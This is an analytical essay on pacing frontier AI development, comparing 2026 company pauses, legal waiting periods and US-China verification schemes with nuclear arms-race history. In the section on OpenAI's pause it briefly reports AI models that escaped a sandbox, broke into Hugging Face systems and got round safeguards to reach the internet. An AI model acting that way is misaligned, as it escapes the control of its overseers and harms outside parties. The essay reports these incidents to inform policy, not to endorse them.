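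The best reply to the case against racing is that if a less careful rival would build the same system anyway, a country that stays out gives up the benefits and still faces the danger. Dziuda makes this point about firms, and it applies to states as well. The case against racing is therefore stronger as a reason not to start a race than as a reason to leave one, and much depends on whether the rival is really racing.

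### Races against rivals who were not racing

Governments have been badly wrong before about whether they were in a race. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay based on books by the historian Richard Rhodes and the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, describes two cases. In one, Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in August 1939. They and many of the scientists who later built the American bomb feared that Hitler would get one first. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project consumed 0.4% of American national income.

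Germany had dropped out early, in June 1942, when Hitler decided against a full bomb programme. His advisers expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other arms production needed the materials and workers. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Edward Teller raised the same fear in the United States and, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, privately urged a delay for more calculations. The Americans concluded that this was very unlikely and carried on. They tested the first bomb two months after Germany surrendered. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

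The second case began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the first satellite, Sputnik. A month after Sputnik, the Gaither Report warned of a "missile gap". The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. Khrushchev had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", but he had not made the crash effort that Americans feared. By then the United States had rushed to build the kind of weapon that later presidents found hard to take off alert.

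The essay also cites the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers but the Soviet Union built only 93 of the type in question. Soviet leaders made a similar mistake in the 1970s. They assumed that the United States was secretly breaking the treaty banning biological weapons, when President Nixon had in fact shut down the American programme. Partly because of that assumption, they built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

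These cases show that a state can race alone for years, but not how often that happens, because they were chosen as examples of it. The essay's claim that the Manhattan Project brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade is a guess. The essay also mentions that American officials made the opposite error and underestimated a rival. They expected the Soviet Union to need ten years to build a bomb, and it needed four. And the fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, because German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom.

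A mistaken belief in a race is like a false alarm that lasts for years. The United States took about four years to discover that the missile gap did not exist, even though its leaders had far more time to check than any president would have during a missile attack. Extra time therefore helps only if someone uses it to find out what the rival is doing.

Rendall and colleagues suspect that the United States may be making this mistake about China. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and no clear public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of China's Alibaba announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more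 than $53 billion of investment. This shows that a large company has ambitions, but not that the state has begun a sprint, which it could keep secret.

American companies really are racing each other. They sell competing products, can see each other's releases, and have good evidence that their rivals are hurrying. Better intelligence about China might weaken the argument that the United States cannot risk slowing down, but it would not stop these companies from racing each other.

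## What delays have AI companies and governments accepted or proposed?

The two leading American AI companies, though racing each other, both delayed some of their training in the second half of 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, and Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. Neither stopped developing stronger models, and both have reserved the right to take their rivals' behaviour into account.

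### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew this commitment when it updated the policy in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them.

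Other companies had already given themselves similar leeway. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and must announce what it is doing. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework describes some precautions as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would achieve little if only one company took them.

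Such promises are weakest in a close race, when a company can nearly always point to a less careful rival. But an unconditional promise isn't much stronger if the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but that leaves the decision to the company's judgement.

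Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gives rough numbers for Anthropic's position. In his example, the company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping for good while its rivals carry on would therefore lower the chance by 20 percentage points.

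Whether stopping lowers a company's chance of success depends on how likely its rivals are to follow. Suppose a joint slowdown would raise that chance to 95%, an invented figure. Stopping for good would then be better only if the rivals were at least 57% likely to join. If the company could resume when nobody followed, and the delay had lowered its chance of success by only five percentage points, a 25% likelihood would be enough.

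Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends this kind of temporary pause. One company would stop its frontier training, move staff to products and alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend), and resume training if the others did not stop too. Irving also doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies rarely do.

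The weak point in Dearnaley's numbers is the gap between 80% and 60%, because every company in the race may believe it is the careful one, and they can't all be right.

### OpenAI's pause

In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its main request, quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the means to slow down later, which is an easier request to sign than a commitment to slow down now. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), all the frontier companies had settled on the mild word "pacing" by August.

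In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical abilities in cyberattack, and it delayed the model's release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

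*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's other measures. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer while researchers tried smaller ones. Researchers also had to move experiments into more secure environments one by one, and many experiments involving Astra were still waiting in mid-August. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and admitted "great cost and delays to frontier research".

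Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Three months later it was also delaying training, though Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company can stop valuable work during a race without a government order or a rival's promise. But it stopped because something had already gone wrong, and it restarted the work as engineers secured each part. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

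Amodei thought every company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. He wrote in his September essay that a more capable group of AI agents, equally badly aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. In 2023 he had agreed with the objection that nobody would know how to use the time gained by slowing down, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 models showed plenty of it, and he thought another year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

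### Anthropic's steps in November

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, made proposals for a law and described steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

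Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and said the wait might get longer.

A third step, which affected customers, was to pause the general release of new frontier models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, writes that Anthropic did this until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, and some launches slipped as a result. The pause makes it harder for criminals to use a new model, and it probably costs the company sales. But it does little to slow the race, because Anthropic's researchers can still use an unreleased model once the 14 days are over.

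Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior. This may slow the company more than the delays do, since fewer experienced people are left to make models stronger. By the end of November, its staff had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

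Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it. Investors also had reason to care, because the company had raised $81 billion in a stock market debut only 11 days before the announcement (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

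Another reader of StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the delay was a real sacrifice, asking if Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out from the essay. The external evaluators now working inside the company are better placed to check, and a false claim would be risky because so many employees could expose it.

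### Why six weeks of delay may buy only three days

The AI Futures Project modeled how much the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even double that estimate would be less than a week.

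His explanation is that Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping research and development. Its researchers can keep improving existing models and looking for better ways to train the next one. When the run starts, it will benefit from six more weeks of discoveries.

Suppose the run would have taken 100 days if it had started in November, but by January researchers have found a method that gives the same result with 30% less computing. The run then takes 70 days, so it makes up 30 days of the delay and finishes only 12 days late. If the company's older models can do most of the research in the meantime, those 12 days barely slow its work.

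In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe the same problem in a different plan, which would limit how good a model's pretraining could be. Improvements that researchers have found but not yet used accumulate into what is called an overhang. If the limit ends or a company breaks it, progress can jump most of the way back to where it would have been without the limit. They also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to turn into superhuman AI researchers through later stages of training alone, in which case the start date of the next pretraining run matters even less.

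If Lifland is right, Anthropic also gave up less than Amodei's comparison with its rivals implies. Losing six weeks of a three-month lead would be serious, but a company that can recover nearly all of that time would keep most of its lead.

However, the estimate of two or three days measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. The six-week delay will also have been worthwhile if people used it to make the weights harder to steal by the time training begins, or to align the model better. Those benefits come from the work people did during the delay, so they would be just as large if it had not slowed capabilities at all.

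### How much time a waiting period buys

A waiting period works differently because it recurs with every new model and slows the research itself. Amodei compared it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it slows the loop in which each model helps build the next.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström uses a quick calculation to show how little 14 days would achieve. If AI that nobody can stop is six model generations away, six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. He considers this estimate generous to Anthropic because it assumes no progress during the waits.

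In practice researchers would keep working with the previous model. If they work at a fraction *r* of the speed they could reach with the new one, a wait of *W* days costs them

*W* × (1 − *r*).

If they work half as fast with the old model, a 14-day wait sets them back seven days, and six such waits set them back 42. The delay is probably shorter at present. The Straits Times reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If losing all AI help would slow the work by less than half, losing only the newest model for two weeks must delay it by less than a week. The delay would grow if later models were much better researchers than their predecessors.

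Lifland ran a more detailed model, and so did Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Their estimates of how much later each milestone would arrive are:

| Length of each wait | AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
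|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland stresses that the ranges around his medians are very wide. For the longer wait, he also generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. The figures for 14 days assume that the wait continues until the milestone, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. If Anthropic waits and OpenAI does not, OpenAI may reach the milestone first, and the world would then gain less time than the table shows.

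Even the longer wait delays progress by only 126 days in Gould and Bostock's results, about a third of a year, which is well short of Amodei's own goal of an extra year or two. The delay is a little over twice as long as the wait that causes it. If that ratio held for longer waits, which is only a guess, companies would have to wait almost six months each time to gain a year. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies be allowed to do AI research using only models trained at least nine months earlier. At the same rough ratio, that would gain about 19 months.

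Anthropic's 14-day wait is therefore a small step, but probably a useful one. If the company kept to it, it would gain several times as much time as it did from the six-week training delay. Lifland also sees value in practising the technique before a longer wait becomes necessary.

Häggström's main objection is moral. Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days but will not do so unless his competitors do too. Häggström thinks that anyone who may be about to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. The strategic reply is that if Anthropic waited alone, a less careful company might get there first. But this reply is weaker against a wait than against a complete stop. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would set Anthropic back by about two months on the way to fully automated research. Anthropic might lose the lead but would still be close enough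 to influence what happens next.

### Turning the wait into law

Amodei wants Congress to require the longer wait. The law he proposes would bar using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. The other four parts of the law are risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a power to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

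Much would depend on how the law defined "significantly". A company could bring out a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and say that none of them had to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the law compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements would add up until a new model had to wait as well.

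In her design, developers would copy a model at intervals during training and send an auditor a hash of each copy, a short code that identifies its exact weights. For a set period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, they could use the copy only for safety testing. An auditor could make an exception in an emergency, for example if the developer needed a corrected model to fight a harmful one. Training could continue during the wait, because blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer hashes and would cause unused discoveries to pile up.

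Larsen and colleagues point out that waiting also creates an overhang. While the rule is in force, each company has a stronger model ready that it is not yet allowed to use for research. If the rule collapsed, all of the companies could start using those models at once.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios story of December 2026. He meant that a company was trying to shape the rules in its own favour. The charge has some basis, because Anthropic would like the law to require its rivals to do things it has already chosen to do, and a large company can afford risk assessments and licensed testers more easily than a small one.

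But the waiting period would burden the leading companies most, since only their models are strong enough to trigger it, and companies behind them could use the time to catch up. Two other parts of the plan are odd choices for a company seeking protection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that companies that obey the new law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The charge of capture is a good reason to look closely at whom each rule would burden, but not a reason to think that the rules would fail.

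Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic, agrees with Amodei on both of those points but objects to his strategy, which is to lead the industry so that other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices. He argues that by being among the leaders, Anthropic also encourages those companies to race towards superintelligence, and that the practices they copy are still not good enough.

### How other developers responded

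The leaders of several rival companies had backed Amodei's general call in September. *AI leaders beg* names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Their support did not commit them to any particular delay. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

OpenAI has come closest to making a proposal of its own. On 22 November its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposed comparing companies' models by perplexity as a possible yardstick for joint limits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. He disclosed some of OpenAI's own measurements, although this would help competitors see where it stood. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central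 idea that developers would agree not to pass a certain level until they could understand and monitor their models better, for instance by replacing today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

Critics quickly found problems with this measure. Davidmanheim points out that companies divide text into pieces of different sizes. Anthropic uses more pieces per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look closer to any fixed limit. Larsen and colleagues add that a company could cheat, for example by building a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would have infinitely bad perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They expect that auditors would catch such a crude trick but might miss a subtler one. They still support the proposal because a flawed common limit could be improved later.

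On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards and limits, to be revised over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. So by December the heads of both leading companies were publicly asking for limits on the whole industry. Each company had also slowed some work on its own, but only for weeks at a time. They wanted longer delays that applied to everyone.

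### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have said more about who should control AI than about how fast anyone should build it. When President Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote to his November essay. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In its account, China said that AI should always remain under human control.

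Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports this, but no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. None of these accounts mentions a limit on the pace of AI development.

Governments have set a clearer precedent for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, Peru, that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defence authorisation act for 2025, which became law a month later, made it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

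Like the detargeting pledge of 1994, the statement in Lima did not require either government to change its forces. It did rule out a system that detects an attack and retaliates without human approval, which could have become tempting as AI improved. The Soviet Union's semi-automatic Perimeter system showed that a government afraid of losing its leaders might partly automate retaliation. But Russia, which inherited Perimeter, was not a party to the statement.

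Requiring human control also doesn't give leaders more time to decide. A president with six minutes to judge a warning already meets that requirement. If AI prepares the warning, the president may have less real control than the rule suggests. Officers identified the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking the sensors themselves. An officer who sees only an AI's summary of the sensor data has less to check it against, and people under pressure tend to trust a machine that has usually been right.

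Several proposals would make human control of nuclear weapons more than a formality. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The word "informing" means the promise covers the people who assess a warning as well as those who carry out an order. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In 2023 members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to deny funding to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control".

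These rules specify which steps a person must take, but they don't give that person more time to think. Some older proposals would, such as Brown and Lewis's war plans that hold the weapons back for days. Officers could then check the original sensor data to see whether the AI had misread it.

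## Which ways of slowing AI does the nuclear record favour?

Governments kept nuclear weapons slow to launch when they could still retaliate after an attack, when a leader could order this alone, and when cheating by the other side would have mattered little. The table compares five ways of slowing AI on the points that decided those cases.

| Measure | Does it give up something valued? | Can rivals see compliance? | Who decides? | What happens at restart? | Can it outlast a change of leader? |
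|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary waiting period | Some research speed | Only through outside evaluators | The company | The company can use the waiting model at once | Only if the next leader agrees |
| Legal waiting period for all domestic developers | Speed, but domestic rivals lose it too | A regulator can; foreign governments mostly cannot | Congress, then an agency | Every company can use its waiting models at once | Probably, since repeal takes another law |
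| Delayed or capped training run | Little for a delay; more for a lasting cap | With access to the data centre | The company, or a regulator | Saved-up discoveries speed up the next run | A delay ends anyway; a cap depends on who set it |
| US–China agreement | The leader's chance to pull away and the follower's chance to catch up | Only with inspections | Both governments | A race to resume | Perhaps, but either side can withdraw |
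| Steps that make falling behind less costly | Some advantage over rivals | Shared research, yes; protected weapons, only partly | Governments and companies | Less fear of the other side restarting | Physical protection can; promises to share may not |

### What companies can do alone

A company can start a waiting period as quickly as Bush took the bombers off alert in 1991, because it needs nobody's consent. But the United States still had missiles to protect it, and a company that waits has no similar protection. The company can also stop waiting as easily as it started. Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause under the same chief executive.

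The nuclear record therefore suggests that companies acting alone will not wait long enough to endanger their place in the race. This prediction will be wrong if, by the end of 2027, any frontier company has waited at least 60 days with two models in a row while an equally advanced rival did not.

Delaying a single training run is easier still. It resembles detargeting, which governments liked because it left their missiles as ready as before. If the comparison holds, Anthropic's six-week delay will have no lasting effect on its progress. The comparison will have failed if outside tests in early 2028 show Anthropic's models clearly behind their earlier trend while its rivals have kept to theirs. Even then, Anthropic might have fallen behind because it moved staff to safety work.

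A lasting cap would slow a company more, but it wouldn't have to leave its chips idle. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. The company would earn money from chips it could no longer use for research, much as the Air Force saved money by taking its bombers off alert. Companies would therefore probably accept a joint cap more readily than a joint halt. This prediction would be wrong if they agreed to a halt while still refusing a cap.

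### A wait required by law

The nuclear record is less useful for judging a waiting period required by law, because de-alerting never involved rival companies within one country. A law would remove one strong reason not to wait, since every American developer would lose the same number of days. Chinese developers would lose none, and American companies could still cite this when asking for exemptions.

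The nuclear record suggests that leaving the details to an agency with a competing goal is risky. Bush and Obama left alert levels to the Pentagon, which ran the missiles and kept them ready. Congress would do something similar if it let an agency decide which models have "significantly greater capabilities" and so must wait. An agency that also had to keep the United States ahead of China would find many reasons to grant exemptions. If Congress leaves the definition to such an agency, most new frontier models in the law's first two years will probably not have to wait. If most do wait the full period, the Pentagon's example was a poor guide to how the agency would behave.

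A president can also act without Congress. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. Officials can therefore restrict a model quickly under existing powers, but their successors could lift the restriction just as quickly, whereas a law would be harder to repeal.

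An AI slowdown may also have public support that de-alerting never had. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll from early October in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it too slow. Few voters probably noticed that Bush and Obama left the missiles on alert. A president who abandoned an AI slowdown might lose more support than they did, although people who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast may still vote on other issues.

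### Counting chips and inspecting training runs

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because frontier models need so many specialised chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips, because inspectors would struggle to find a secret data centre once it was built.

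Larger data centres are harder to hide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that a data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would be easy to find, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one equal to 10,000. They are unsure about data centres equal to 1,000 H100s and expect those below 100 to be hard to find.

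Investigators could start with sales records, electricity use and owners' declarations. These would reveal large data centres and missing shipments, but not chips that were never honestly recorded. A report by the think tank CNAS (2025) cites a start-up founder's estimate that China had more than 100,000 H100s in 2024, despite American export controls. Chinese sellers described using foreign shell companies and labelling shipments as tea or toys.

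Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a plan by the AI Futures Project, give the more reassuring figure that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. They add that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. One per cent of a very large stock may still be enough for a dangerous project, especially if researchers find ways to train models with fewer chips.

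A rough count of chips could begin now, since the sales records exist. Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to find its larger groups of chips and move them into declared facilities. Secure chips that report their own use would take longer. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that chips able to resist secret tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop.

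Inspectors would also have to check training runs, because a chip count doesn't show what the chips are doing. Dean and Larsen want companies to log every job, with the chip-hours it took, who ran it and which model it used. They concede that the basic version of their method would be too easy to cheat, but think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. The same logs could show when a company first used a new model for research, which a regulator would need to know to enforce a waiting period.

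Inspectors with access to a company's logs could detect a declared training run that was too large, or a model that the company put to work too early. They would miss training on hidden chips, and they could not tell whether a permitted model was dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this last problem with the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors under that treaty measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Nobody has a comparable instrument for harmful AI. Inspectors could therefore check a limit on computing much more convincingly than a promise to build only safe models.

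Some uses of AI may be as hard to inspect as a submarine at sea. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Large data centres are more like silos, because they stay in one place and inspectors can return to them.

### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Outsiders who work inside an AI company can see whether staff follow safety procedures, how they train models and what has recently gone wrong. Amodei calls this kind of access the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

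Both leading companies adopted versions of the idea in 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

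With enough access, such evaluators would probably notice quickly if a company broke its own waiting period, because researchers around them would be using the new model. They could miss work outside the agreed scope, and they could not search for a secret project elsewhere. They also depend on the company's goodwill for access. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that deals with part of this problem. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and Congress's auditors would report each year on whether AI auditing firms were still independent of the industry.

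Embedded evaluation is the closest to ready of these ways to check a slowdown inside the United States. It would do much less to reassure Beijing, because American companies choose the evaluators. Scher and colleagues propose that the US and Chinese governments instead supply auditors to selected high-risk organisations. No company has yet tried having a rival government's auditors in its offices.

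Whistleblowers could expose a hidden data centre or a false log that no inspector knew to look for. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so a large secret project would have to keep many people quiet. Their draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people reporting violations and offer asylum to informants and their families. Nuclear inspections have never had protections like these. But a small, loyal team might not leak, and an informant in an authoritarian state would risk much more than losing a job. The possibility of a leak may deter cheating, but governments could not rely on one coming in time.

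### The race to resume

Detecting a secret restart quickly matters most when the countries are close in AI capability. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Suppose instead that both countries agree to stop while the United States is six months ahead, and China secretly starts again. The United States would lose ground until it detected the restart and got its own research back to full speed, so it can safely wait only if those two steps take less than six months in total.

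If detection takes one month and restarting takes another, the United States is still four months ahead when it resumes. If detection takes four months and restarting takes three, China is a month ahead by then. An American president who expected the slower timetable would be tempted to restart at the first suspicion, or would never agree to stop.

China, by contrast, has no lead to use up while it investigates, so if the United States cheats, China falls further behind from the first day. The table shows where each party would stand when it returned to full speed.

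| Position when the other side cheats | One month to detect, one to restart | Four months to detect, three to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Six months ahead | Four months ahead | One month behind |
| Level | Two months behind | Seven months behind |
| Six months behind | Eight months behind | Thirteen months behind |

Quick detection protects the leader's lead, but it can only limit how much further the other party falls behind. The party behind needs to know that the gap will never be large enough for the leader to disarm it or dictate terms. Suppose, for illustration, that a twelve-month lead would be decisive. China could accept the agreement with the quick timetable, which would leave it eight months behind, but not with the slow one, which would leave it thirteen months behind. If the two countries started level, either could accept even the slow timetable. Letting the party behind catch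 up would therefore make an agreement easier for it to trust, but the leader would have to give up its head start.

A slowdown is easier to protect against cheating than a complete stop. If both countries work at half speed, one that cheats by working at full speed gains only half a month of progress on the other each month. If the other country had a six-month lead, it would have twelve months to detect the cheating and return to full speed before losing that lead. But if the cheat's new models speed up its research, it could gain more than a month of progress each month.

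The leader can restart faster if it keeps its chips and researchers together, but a rival that does the same can also cheat quickly. Missiles switched off in their silos pose the same problem. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would resemble putting warheads in distant depots. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much longer to intervene. They still chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using existing models.

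### Two plans for a deal with China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Their draft agreement would stop AI from advancing, possibly for decades, until researchers had made it safe. It would ban new training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility.

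The draft also bans research into more efficient training. The computing needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the permitted limit would achieve as much as one 81 times larger does today, so a limit on computing alone would soon do little to restrain capability. But to enforce the ban on research, inspectors would have to monitor researchers' ideas as well as what they build, and a few people with ordinary computers might be able to make a forbidden discovery.

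A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection. If an executive council approved the request by consensus, the inspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. This is a serious weakness, because the agreement's safety depends on finding secret sites quickly.

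A country could withdraw from the draft agreement with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up its larger groups of chips or make them unusable. A government that had decided to race would be unlikely to do this. As Scher and colleagues note, the 1987 missile treaty was meant to last indefinitely, yet the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it. The draft ultimately relies on force, since members could sabotage or even bomb a project that was heading for superintelligence, and the others would promise not to treat this as aggression. It is hard to believe a nuclear power would keep that promise after an attack on its own territory.

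Critics might also fear that governments would track chips and researchers to tighten control over people. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Their reply is a good argument against racing, but a weaker one against a milder slowdown that would need less surveillance.

The AI Futures Project wants AI development to slow but continue. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States cannot gain enough time by acting alone. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

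The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such a deal, called Plan A. In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040. They make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. They also deliberately ensure that each could destroy the other's computing power. Rodriguez and Cox report that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, and that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion. AI would advance more slowly than in a race, but still quickly. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

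Plan A deals with the race to resume better than the draft agreement does. Under it, public research would make cheating easier to notice, and letting others catch up would reassure the party that is behind, which quick detection cannot do. But many American officials want to keep China behind. Amodei favours coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips, and he rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Export controls may protect the American lead, but they make it harder to persuade China that a slowdown would not leave it permanently weaker.

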